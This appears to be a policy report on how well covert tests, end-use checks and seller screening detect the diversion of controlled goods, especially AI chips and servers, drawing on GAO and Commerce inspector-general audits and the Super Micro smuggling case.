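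CBP's records later showed that people had noticed some of this activity. A resident reported one of the crossings, and Border Patrol agents searched for the investigators' car but did not find it, although it was parked nearby. At a border post that had closed for the night, a camera picked up investigators taking photographs. An agent pulled them over three miles away, glanced at the driver's badge and let them go without recording their names. Homeland Security said he had followed procedure. The investigators could not have known at the scene that a resident had reported them, so testers need the agency's records to distinguish violations that nobody noticed from those that agents noticed but failed to stop.

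At the time, CBP had 972 Border Patrol agents on the Canadian border and 11,986 on the Mexican border. The crossings tested controls on arrivals, whereas a smuggler of AI chips would be taking them out of the country.

### Tests with thousands of attempts

Front companies appear in several chip cases, and a seller who checks a company's registration papers is relying on whoever set the company up. A shell company has no real business but can still own property and hold a bank account. International standards against money laundering require that its real owners can be traced, so the firms that form these companies are supposed to ask customers for identification. Political scientists ran the largest covert test of whether they do.

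In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, according to *Global Shell Games*, their original paper. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need. They randomly varied the customer's nationality and the wording of the email. In some emails they hinted at corruption or terrorist financing, and in others they offered to pay extra.

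The researchers sorted the outcomes into five groups: no reply, refusal, non-compliant, partly compliant and compliant. To count as compliant, a firm generally had to ask for government photo identification, usually a copy of a passport. Non-replies were the hardest to interpret, because a firm might have spotted the risk or might just have been busy. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour*, point out that firms refused low-risk and high-risk customers at similar rates, and conclude that only a small minority were quietly screening out suspicious customers.

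Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, reported that offers to pay extra made firms less likely to follow the rules, while a mention of international law had no significant effect. Hints of corruption reduced both replies and compliance. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, studied 1,639 of these firms in 176 countries and found that those in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, complied less than those in developing countries.

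The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 6,000 firms. Governments had tightened their rules in the meantime, but compliance had apparently not improved and may have fallen.

This design avoids some weaknesses of the government tests. The researchers made many attempts, and because they assigned the wording at random, they can attribute differences in the replies to it. But they compiled their list of firms through Google searches, so it may not represent the whole industry. The emails also measured only what firms said they would require, and a firm that promised a company without identification might still have asked for it before registering one.

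### How much a few misses prove

If a control catches each independent attempt with probability p, it misses n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, as with a smuggler's repeated shipments. Testers who have had n misses and no catches can ask how high p could be before such a result had less than a 5% chance. The answer, a one-sided 95% upper bound, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a control misses both shipments in two covert tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its detection rate is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. A control that stopped three out of four smugglers would still miss two in a row about 6% of the time. If it misses all thirty shipments in thirty tests, the upper bound falls to 9.5%.

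| Test | Attempts | Caught | Highest detection probability that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's mailed dummies (the two items named) | 2 | 0 | 78% |
| GAO's purchases of radioactive material, 2022 | 2 | 0 | 78% |
| GAO's duffel-bag crossings (three areas) | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| GAO's false driver's licences at drug-testing sites | 24 | 0 | 12% |
| A hypothetical series of 30 | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |

In the drug-testing case, which Kutz described in 2007, investigators used false licences to pose as truck drivers giving urine samples, and they got into all 24 sites they tried. This is far better evidence of a general weakness than two parcels or two purchases, though its strength depends on how GAO chose the sites.

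The 2009 export test deserves more weight than its 78% figure suggests, because the result is consistent with officials' earlier statement that they could not search every parcel. If officers opened 2% of parcels, two would both get through unopened 96% of the time. But the test adds little to what the officials admitted, and it cannot distinguish an inspection rate of 2% from one of 0.02%.

Measuring a very low rate would take far more parcels. To show with 95% confidence that officers catch fewer than 1%, testers would need 299 misses in a row. If the true rate were 1%, a thousand parcels would produce about ten catches, give or take six. Each parcel would need a dummy, a cover identity and a cooperating official at the other end. CBP does not count its ordinary inspections of export cargo, but doing so would be a much cheaper way to estimate the chance of selection. Covert tests are more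 useful for estimating the other part of the detection probability, the chance that officers recognise a violation once they have selected it.

A claim about all of CBP's sites requires a random sample. For a margin of error of 10 points at 95% confidence, the standard formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 sites, cautiously assuming that half would fail. Correcting for the limited number of sites reduces this to 96 / (1 + 95/655), or about 84. GAO gives 85 tests a year, a difference probably due to rounding, and 243 for a margin of 5 points. CBP's busiest year for nuclear tests had 42, including some repeat visits. Separate estimates for airports, seaports and land crossings would each need their own sample.

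CBP's testers said they could not afford a valid sample. At the average cost of $900 each, 85 tests would have cost less than $80,000 a year, out of a budget of about $200,000. But a test with a radioactive source probably costs more than average, and staff time may have been scarcer than money.

Testers would still learn little about the weakest sites from a random sample. Suppose that 650 of the 655 sites catch every smuggler and the other five catch none. A random sample of 85 sites has about an even chance of including none of the five. The results would then suggest a perfect system, even though a smuggler who knew about the five could always get through. To find such sites, testers have to search for them using tips and past cases. As with targeted inspections, the results of that search cannot show how common such gaps are, so CBP needs both random and targeted tests.

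The assumption that test results are independent is also weak. CBP's role players sometimes carry out several tests at one place on the same day, so ten misses there may reflect one badly run shift rather than ten separate failures.

### Tip-offs and secret results

A warning before a covert test would make a control look better than it is, and the written results would not show that anyone had been warned. In 2007 members of Congress were concerned that managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, were tipping off screeners about covert tests. GAO guards against leaks by not consulting insiders. CBP's testers have less protection because they often design the scenario with the offices they are about to test.

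Homeland Security redacted the results of CBP's nuclear tests from GAO's public report, which states only that success rates differed between types of site. In the 2020 audit, officials redacted the share of smuggling tests that checkpoint agents passed in 2018. GAO's 2006 airport tests, in which investigators carried explosive components past screeners, are also classified except for a brief summary.

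Officials have good reason to keep test results secret, since a published list of weak sites would help smugglers, but they have applied secrecy more widely than that reason requires. DHS OIG reviewed 31 test reports that CBP's testers had marked as classified. Staff could not explain why, and CBP's own specialist later decided that the reports had been over-classified. Publishing an overall detection rate without naming sites would reveal less, and a high rate would help deter smugglers.

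Secrecy also makes it harder to see whether anyone fixed the problem. After the 19 missed port tests in fiscal 2018, the office that tracked remedies had one corrective action plan, though its officials thought some of the misses did not warrant one. The Border Patrol had no such plans for the 44 missed checkpoint tests. The testers made recommendations in only seven of 17 scenarios with a miss, and addressed none to a particular person or office. In three of the seven, they only told staff to follow existing policy.

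Covert tests can find the same problems year after year. CBP's testers reported several of the same faults for 2009–2011 and again for 2012–2013, including officers who did not follow procedures and equipment that did not always work. Border Patrol managers acted in 2013 on weaknesses that tests had first exposed in 2009. The October 2015 testimony *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* listed all of GAO's recommendations on the programme as still open. CBP changed its procedures after GAO drove radioactive material across the border in 2006, but GAO found in 2008, and again in 2018, that CBP had not implemented the changes properly.

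A well-run programme of covert tests would estimate the chance of catching someone who behaves like the testers, but not how many smugglers there are. Real smugglers may behave differently. GAO limits itself to public information, whereas prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers had help from inside the company, which would make them harder to catch. An invented buyer may also be easier to spot than a real one. When GAO's investigators applied to buy surplus military equipment, a Defense Department official phoned to ask why the applicant had no credit history, then accepted a cover story and a forged bill. A front company that had traded for several years might not have prompted the call.

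### From a parcel to a pallet of servers

None of these tests involved AI chips. The 2009 export test is the closest comparison, but its investigators spent about $14,300 on all their purchases, about a twentieth of the price of one AI server. They decided against buying the oscilloscope because it cost more than $7,500.

A large order gives a seller more reason and more time to ask questions. The buyer usually pays through a bank rather than with a credit card, and the shipment needs a forwarder, an airline and, at that value, normally an export declaration. Each of these creates a record that someone could check. A parcel of sensors leaves fewer records, so a pallet of servers is probably harder to ship abroad than the ease of mailing a parcel suggests.

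The purchasing half of the test seems to carry over better. In the Texas case, Lenovo's compliance staff asked Hsu who would use the baseboards, and he lied, much as GAO's investigators lied to the gyro chip's manufacturer. The order was worth thousands of times more, but the seller still relied on what the buyer said. A large order may attract less suspicion than a small one if the buyer looks like a growing data-centre company, because such companies normally place big orders.

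GAO could test AI chip sales cheaply by stopping before payment. Its investigators got a written price for the oscilloscope and confirmed with the seller that the purchase would have gone through. They could do the same for servers at every major distributor and a sample of resellers, and record which sellers asked for proof that the buyer had a data centre. This would miss any checks that sellers carry out only when payment is due. Sellers might also warn each other about the bogus company, so the first few approaches would be the most informative.

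Shipping would be harder to test, but it could be done. A manufacturer could supply non-working servers, and customs officers abroad could check the seals, as foreign police did in 2009. If officers at an American airport opened the crate, the testers could also learn whether the officers recognised the contents. Twenty such shipments with no catches would put the detection probability for shipments with the same kind of cover story below 14%.

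The 2009 boxes never reached a buyer because the foreign police mailed them back. Smuggled servers go on to a customer, so a test of the whole route would have to include the officials who later visit that customer.

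## Visits to the buyer after delivery

A visit to the buyer is the last chance for officials to notice that a server is missing. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. It makes pre-licence checks before shipment to find out whether the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications after delivery to find out whether the goods are where they should be. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS made 1,509 end-use checks in fiscal 2023, up 46% from 1,033 ten years earlier. The number of licence applications BIS processed grew by 53% over the same period.

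### From selection to follow-up

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how the bureau (BIS) carries out checks related to Russia and Belarus. Export compliance specialists pick cases by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations, and a supervisor approves their choices. The specialist then tells the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, and tries to get papers such as the invoice from the exporter. An export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government. In countries that no officer covers, BIS sends special agents from the United States.

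At the site, the officer looks for the goods, checks whether the buyer is using them as promised, and collects evidence such as photographs. The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

| Rating | What the officer found | What the specialist should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and the rules allow | Nothing |
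| Unfavourable | Signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Open an investigative lead and add the parties to an internal watch list |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused, could not be found or could not account for the goods | Add the parties to the watch list and consider them for the public Unverified List |

The watch list flags companies for closer screening when they apply for a licence. It therefore has little effect when a buyer's next order needs no licence, as was usually the case for AI chips going to Malaysia until November 2026. Pre-licence checks have the same limit, because only a licence application prompts them. BIS can still visit the buyer after delivery, since specialists also select shipments that went out without a licence.

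An American officer has no power to enter a warehouse in another country, so a visit needs the host government's consent and the company's cooperation. Some governments give consent readily. Singapore's prime minister said in November 2026 that his country could facilitate American checks on how buyers use AI chips, according to The Straits Times. In China, officers depend on the commerce ministry, which can delay a visit or decline to arrange it.

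When a government holds up a check, BIS can punish the company. In October 2022 it announced that after 60 days of delay it would start moving the company onto the Unverified List, and that after another 60 days it could put the company on the Entity List. Companies on the Entity List generally need a licence for American goods and often cannot get one. This gives a large Chinese manufacturer a strong reason to press its government to allow the visit. A front company has much less to lose, because its owners can register another one.

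Asking for consent also gives the buyer notice. A manufacturer can't easily conceal a missing machine tool in a week or two, but a dishonest one has time to try. BIS accepts this because it usually couldn't visit at all without announcing the visit first.

### China and Hong Kong

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), gives the most complete figures on how rarely these visits happen. It compares post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong with all American exports there over five fiscal years.

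| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications | Share of exports | One verification for every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 0.0054% | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 0.0041% | 24,600 exports |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 0.0031% | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 0.0125% | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 0.0097% | 10,300 exports |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 0.0069% | 14,600 exports |

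The auditors describe this rate as "less than 1 percent", which is true but makes it sound higher than it was. Even in the best year, the rate was one-eightieth of 1%.

Verifications nearly quadrupled in fiscal 2023, which began in October 2022, just before BIS announced its 60-day policy. The threat of listing may have persuaded Chinese officials to allow more visits. China also dropped its strict Covid restrictions that winter, so the policy probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

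The percentages understate how closely BIS watches sensitive goods, because the denominator includes every export to China and Hong Kong, from soybeans to aircraft parts. BIS objected to the same measure in the Russia audit, arguing that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many of the rest, such as farm goods, pose no security risk. The jurisdiction argument is doubtful, since BIS rules formally cover most civilian goods leaving the country, even though few need a licence. But the risk argument is sound. If only 1% of these exports were sensitive and BIS aimed every verification at them, it would have checked about one sensitive export in 146, or 0.7%. Neither audit gives the number of sensitive exports, so the true rate is unknown.

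The number of visits also matters more than the percentage of goods visited, as with sampling from a register. If 2% of sensitive goods had gone missing and BIS picked 174 sensitive items at random, it would have a 97% chance of choosing at least one missing item. BIS doesn't pick at random, though, so it can't use its results to estimate how much has gone missing.

The 642 figure is itself too high because it counts verifications that supervisors had approved, whether or not anyone carried them out. The auditors found 99 still open in the case system, and in 23 of those cases nobody had made the visit. The goods in those 23 cases were worth $1.75 million, about the price of six AI servers. BIS had the descriptions of the goods removed from the public version of the audit, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them were chips.

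Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but the specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this after a favourable visit and five days after any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years. In 13 cases the specialists had not put a Chinese party with a bad result on the watch list, and in five they had not opened the required investigative lead.

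Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor has to open each record to find one. BIS has no plans to add alerts because it intends to replace its computer systems. A supervisor with a spreadsheet and a monthly reminder could have caught most of the overdue checks.

BIS accepted the auditors' two recommendations, for supervisors to follow each verification through to closure and to report on progress to the head of enforcement. It rejected the finding that it had not taken adequate action on China, saying that end-use checks are only "one part" of its enforcement work. The auditors replied that the checks are its main way of verifying that goods have not been diverted. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) is closer to the auditors' view and calls the checks a critical element of its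 efforts. BIS also said it was fixing the previous administration's weaknesses, although the audited years began in October 2019, during President Trump's first term.

### Choosing whom to visit

In the Russia and Belarus audit, which BIS received first, the auditors looked more closely at how specialists choose what to check. BIS imposed strict controls on exports to both countries after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and it has a policy of refusing licences for the restricted goods. Specialists therefore looked mainly for shipments to other countries that someone might send on to Russia or Belarus.

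The auditors interviewed all eight specialists who chose the checks. BIS issues a targeting guide every year, but most of the specialists did not say they used it, and one was unfamiliar with it. One searched shipments from 12 months earlier, while another went back as far as five years. None carried out a risk assessment or kept records of the analysis behind their choices.

Having specialists search in different ways has some merit, because a smuggler would find it harder to learn the pattern. But without records of what each specialist did, BIS can't compare their methods and learn which ones work. A five-year search is reasonable for a machine tool that stays bolted to a factory floor, but servers can be gone within weeks, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case.

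Specialists search for shipments to check mostly by hand. They query several export databases, copy the results into spreadsheets and look for anything odd. There are millions of records a year, and a senior BIS official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". Some new specialists lack the clearance to run their own queries, so they work from spreadsheets colleagues give them. The case system, which BIS originally designed for tracking investigations, cannot combine data from several sources or suggest which shipments deserve a visit.

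The auditors had reported some of these problems in 2020, when they found that specialists used different selection methods and that checks stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced only explained how to enter data.

### What the visits found

In fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers made 2,988 end-use checks worldwide, and BIS classed 676 of them as mainly related to Russia or Belarus.

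| Rating | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 143 | 401 | 544 |
| Unfavourable | 2 | 36 | 38 |
| Unverified | 29 | 65 | 94 |
| All checks | 174 | 502 | 676 |

BIS said that almost 20% of these checks had a bad result, and that this showed they were effective. The figure does suggest that the specialists were choosing sensible places to check, despite their methods. But 94 of the 132 bad results were unverified, meaning the officer could not complete the check. Officers found signs of a violation in the other 38, or 5.6% of all checks. Some of the unverified buyers were probably smugglers, and others were probably just hard to reach.

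BIS nearly tripled the number of checks from 2022 to 2023, and the share with a bad result rose slightly, from 18% to 20%. If specialists had already been visiting nearly all the suspicious buyers in 2022, the extra visits in 2023 should have gone to less suspicious ones, and the share should have fallen. It did not, which suggests that many more buyers deserved a visit, though the mix of cases may also have changed as smuggling routes to Russia developed.

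These figures don't show how many of the 544 favourable ratings were right. The evidence a supervisor needs to review a rating was often missing. The auditors examined 157 checks, including all 132 with bad results, and in 111 of them the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors therefore sometimes approved ratings without seeing the photographs or invoices behind them.

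### After a bad result

Visits deter smugglers only if a bad result has consequences. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had not produced an investigative lead. For the 94 unverified checks, specialists had put the parties on the watch list promptly in 26 cases, late in 53 and not at all in 15. The longest delay was 706 days, and in 19 cases specialists added the names only after the auditors asked about them. BIS told the auditors that adding a party should take days and blamed the delays on the heavy workload after the new sanctions on Russia.

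BIS used the public Unverified List even less. It listed none of the parties from the 29 unverified checks in 2022, and those from only eight of the 65 in 2023. Listing is not automatic, but specialists conceded that they should have nominated the parties in 19 of the remaining cases. In one of these, a company did not respond to the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

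This is the third kind of failure described at the start, in which officials recognise a problem but do little about it. It also takes the fewest resources to fix. A visit abroad requires flights, staff time and some diplomatic goodwill, while adding a name to a list takes a few minutes.

Prosecution takes much longer. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in the two years and had closed only seven. The auditors say a case generally takes four to five years from opening to closure. The law gives the government five years to bring an export case, so a verification that sits unrated for two years can use up much of that time. David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, encouraged Congress in February 2026 to extend the limit to ten years, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

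### Officers and money

BIS told the auditors that they had overlooked how small its staff was. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst, stationed at ten posts, three of which opened in 2022. Two special agents based in the United States covered the countries between those posts. If the 11 officers had made all 2,988 checks in those two years themselves, each would have made about 136 a year, or more than two a week, often in several countries.

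BIS still had only 12 officers abroad in June 2025, when it told Congress that it wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). The administration requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $235 million. The auditors noted in their May 2026 report that Congress had recently given BIS money specifically to hire more officers for key locations.

BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, compared with 585 funded positions in 2024, of which 52 were vacant. Torres Trade Law puts the enforcement share of the request at about $255 million. The request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, 57 other staff to generate leads and prosecute cases, 38 specialised engineers and 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Congress decides the final amount.

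Adding 40 officers to the 12 in post in 2025 would bring the total to about 7,000 checks a year at the rate above. If visits to China and Hong Kong grew in proportion, there would be about 750 a year, covering 0.04% of exports there. The Chinese commerce ministry would have to agree to every visit, though, and hiring more officers would not let BIS make visits the ministry refused.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call (2026). This is plausible for agents who build cases against American companies, since the $140 million Cadence settlement alone was more than half of BIS's 2026 budget. Officers abroad are less likely to pay for themselves because many of the companies they visit have no American assets to seize. Their value lies in preventing later shipments, a benefit that can't be counted in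 a budget.

BIS has never published a convincing account of how many officers it needs. GAO found that BIS's last bureau-wide workforce plan dated from 2016 and did not appear in its budget requests after 2017. When GAO asked for the analysis behind a 2024 estimate of staffing needs, BIS sent material that did not include the model. BIS officials said that unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

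The inspector general's office recommended that BIS estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check each year to reduce the risk sufficiently. BIS refused, arguing that an "arbitrary number" would push officers to rush their visits to meet a target. That worry is fair, since an officer with a quota would prefer to visit cooperative companies near the airport. But BIS already sets annual targets for end-use checks in its performance plan, and it could estimate how many visits it needs without giving each officer a quota. Without that estimate, Congress can't tell whether 40 more officers would be too few or too many.

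BIS also declined to study the cost of replacing its manual searches, because it was already working on automated tools and would introduce them as money became available. The auditors accepted that answer. Better tools may improve results more than extra officers would, since an officer wastes a week if a specialist has chosen the wrong buyer.

### The Super Micro visit

Even if visits were more frequent and better chosen, officers could still be deceived on arrival. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared replica servers for the December 2025 post-shipment verification at the Southeast Asian buyer because the real ones had gone to China.

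The case is partly proven. Ting-Wei Sun, the outside broker, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and awaits sentencing in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, the co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Ruei-Tsang Chang, the manager from the Taiwan office, has not appeared in court. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

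In this case BIS picked the right buyer to check, even though it makes only about 1,500 checks a year worldwide. But the December visit came about seven months after the April and May 2025 shipments that the indictment describes, so even a perfect inspection would have discovered the loss too late to prevent it. The U.S. Department of Justice describes the replicas as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say what the officer concluded. Cameras at the warehouse recorded the preparations, and prosecutors announced charges three months after the visit.

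If the officer had been deceived, the rules would have called for a favourable rating and no further action, and the buyer would have looked more trustworthy than if nobody had visited. A visit that fails to detect deception can therefore do more harm than no visit, and BIS has not published an estimate of how often this happens. It could estimate this by sending a second officer to a random sample of buyers with favourable ratings. That officer would have serial numbers newly obtained from the manufacturer and would not have seen the first report.

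Super Micro's own checks had some success before they failed. As the buyer's orders grew, compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to have the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a sympathetic auditor. If so, the staff noticed the warning signs, but more senior people could overrule them.

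People have proposed several remedies since the charges:

- Inspectors could test what they are shown, by matching serial numbers with the manufacturer's records and asking to see a random sample of machines running. Officials could do some of this remotely, including by video.
- Lawmakers want to require advanced chips to include location-tracking technology and to give Congress more power to review exports to rival countries, according to Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Industry leaders doubt that this would stop the trade.
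- Nvidia is reportedly tightening its own checks on servers containing its chips, as Chen (2026) reported in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*.
- Super Micro's independent directors have been reviewing its trade compliance programme with an outside law firm and consultants, and the company has appointed a new acting head of compliance.
- The inspector general's office wants BIS to keep all the evidence from a visit in one place, so that a supervisor can question the rating.

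Testing the machines would address the alleged deception most directly, and it would cost little. An officer who sees one idle server in a box learns almost nothing about the other boxes in the warehouse. A buyer who has spent billions of dollars on servers should also have to explain why none are running, though new data centres take time to build. Keeping photographs on file would also help, because an engineer at the manufacturer might recognise a replica that an officer had missed.

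Tighter checks by companies are harder to rely on. FDD, a Washington think tank, saw the case as evidence of the limits of industry self-policing in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), but also called the prosecution a major success for federal law enforcement. Both descriptions fit, though the prosecution came after the buyer had ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers. Compliance staff are still worth listening to, because they will usually see an odd order long before BIS does. They need the authority to stop a sale that a senior executive wants to make, and somebody outside the sales department has to choose the auditors.

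### Iraq before 1991

An inspector can also visit the right place, examine genuine goods, count them correctly and still miss the violation. This happened in Iraq, which had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, usually about twice a year, to confirm that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still there and in peaceful use. They found it in order, including at their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990.

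After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of it was at sites Iraq had never declared, and part was at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings earlier inspectors had not visited. Western companies had supplied some of the equipment, in some cases with export licences from their own governments.

The inspectors had followed the rules. The agreement with Iraq concentrated on declared material, and although the International Atomic Energy Agency could request special inspections elsewhere, it had no tradition of doing so and little information about where to look. Every routine visit added to the impression that Iraq was complying. The visits were also too far apart. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract bomb-grade uranium from the declared fuel, hoping to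 build a weapon before inspectors could raise the alarm and other countries could act. The bombing of Iraq in January 1991 interrupted this effort.

In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to deal with undeclared activity. States that accept it must report much more about their nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, generally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already at a site. They can also sample surfaces for traces of undeclared material. Governments have to consent to the agreement, and some have refused.

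End-use checks share the weakness of the old inspections because an officer starts from a shipment on file and goes to the address in the papers. If a buyer has five warehouses and declares one, the officer visits only that one. A company that never appears on an American export record because it bought its servers from the first buyer is unlikely to receive a visit without a tip.

BIS has one advantage over the IAEA of the 1980s. Iraq wrote its own list of nuclear material and could build its own enrichment equipment, but a buyer in Malaysia cannot make Nvidia chips, and the seller knows how many it shipped. An inspector can compare that number with the number of chips on site, as Nvidia did when it counted chips at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison only works if the inspector can get into every site where the buyer claims to keep the chips.

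## How far the sale of AI chips passes through a few hands

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain through which nearly all of a product must pass. AI chips have a narrower one than most controlled goods. Nvidia sells the vast majority of them, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A handful of companies could say roughly how many AI chips exist, which nobody could do for accelerometers.

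Other features should also help. Each server has a serial number and costs about $280,000, so its owner has good reason to keep track of it. A large installation is hard to hide because it needs so much power and cooling, and the buyer may need the vendor's help to set it up. If all this held from the factory to the final user, governments could control AI chips with far fewer inspections than other goods need.

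### Where the argument weakens

The makers' sales records end at the first buyer, and chips may take an indirect route even before reaching that buyer. They may go through several rounds of testing, sometimes on more than one trip. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that some restricted chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing plants provide a plausible reason for the trip. Its September 2026 report identified 50 shipments that it believes went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is less than the price of one server, so their size would not have drawn a customs officer's attention.

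Chips have also leaked from the factory. CNAS (2025) counts Huawei chips made by TSMC among the computing power that China acquired in 2024, although Huawei had been on the US Entity List since 2019.

Serial numbers help an inspector who has a list of where each machine should be and can trust the labels. BIS has no current list of that kind, and someone can move a label to another machine. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly put stickers from genuine servers on dummy ones, Engadget reports.

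The high price of AI chips makes tracking them affordable. Aarne and Grunewald estimate that a year of site inspections costs $2.50 a chip, while a chip in an eight-chip server costs about $35,000. But high prices also make smuggling more profitable. By July 2026 black-market prices had doubled within a few months, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

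AI chips can run only where there is enough power and cooling, but China has plenty of suitable places. Operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Engadget. American officials can visit them only with Beijing's consent. Smaller buyers don't need a special building. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, enough for seven servers that would together draw about 70 kilowatts.

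Vendor support sometimes lets Nvidia see what happens after a sale, but staff who come to check an installation may not ask who owns the company. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a $120 million order that a broker arranged for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still lists the order's 2,400 chips among its alleged diversions, a list that leaves out attempts known to have failed.

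### From the factory to the reseller

The next companies in the chain after Nvidia and TSMC are the server builders, including Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Builders and chip designers sell some machines directly and others through three large distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. According to Avellar and Grunewald, sales are no longer concentrated in a few companies after that point, because the distributors sell mainly to many small resellers.

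Avellar and Grunewald think following every chip's paper trail through this network would be infeasible. They would use checks on export papers mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to forbidden customers. They rate the effectiveness of these checks as low because documents can be forged and companies can hide behind complicated structures.

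Builders have some power over resellers through their contracts. Dell told Reuters that it requires distributors and resellers to follow export rules and may drop any that it learns have broken them, and Super Micro made a similar promise, according to TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*. Each company can act only on violations it discovers. Daniel Gerkin, a Washington lawyer, told Reuters that it is difficult to track goods as they pass from one vendor to the next.

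Further down the supply chain, chips can end up with unexpected owners. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Chinese financing documents describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from an offshoot of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, Nvidia could have screened its own customers perfectly without coming across the liquor seller.

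Many sellers advertise these chips openly because Chinese law does not forbid selling them. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

### What a seller can find out

At the time of sale, the seller can see who the customer claims to be and how much it wants to buy, and can ask where the machines will go and how much power is available there. Comparing the order with the power supply can expose a front company. In May 2025, BIS guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Ten megawatts can run about 1,000 servers with eight H100s each, before cooling.

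Sellers have often had enough information to be suspicious. In most of the alleged cases that Grunewald reviews, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear business use for and got them anyway. Refusing would have meant losing a large sale, so the problem is partly one of incentives, which better software wouldn't change.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that sellers use software to search corporate filings for links between a buyer and restricted companies, and that accredited auditors check whether sellers do this properly. They rate both measures as moderately effective. Checking whether a buyer's line of business fits its stated use is easier, but they give it a low rating. In *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter advises sellers to identify the final user even when the customer is American.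 This is sensible, since Hsu's purchases in the Texas case looked like domestic sales. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) calls for stronger and more consistently enforced verification requirements for intermediaries.

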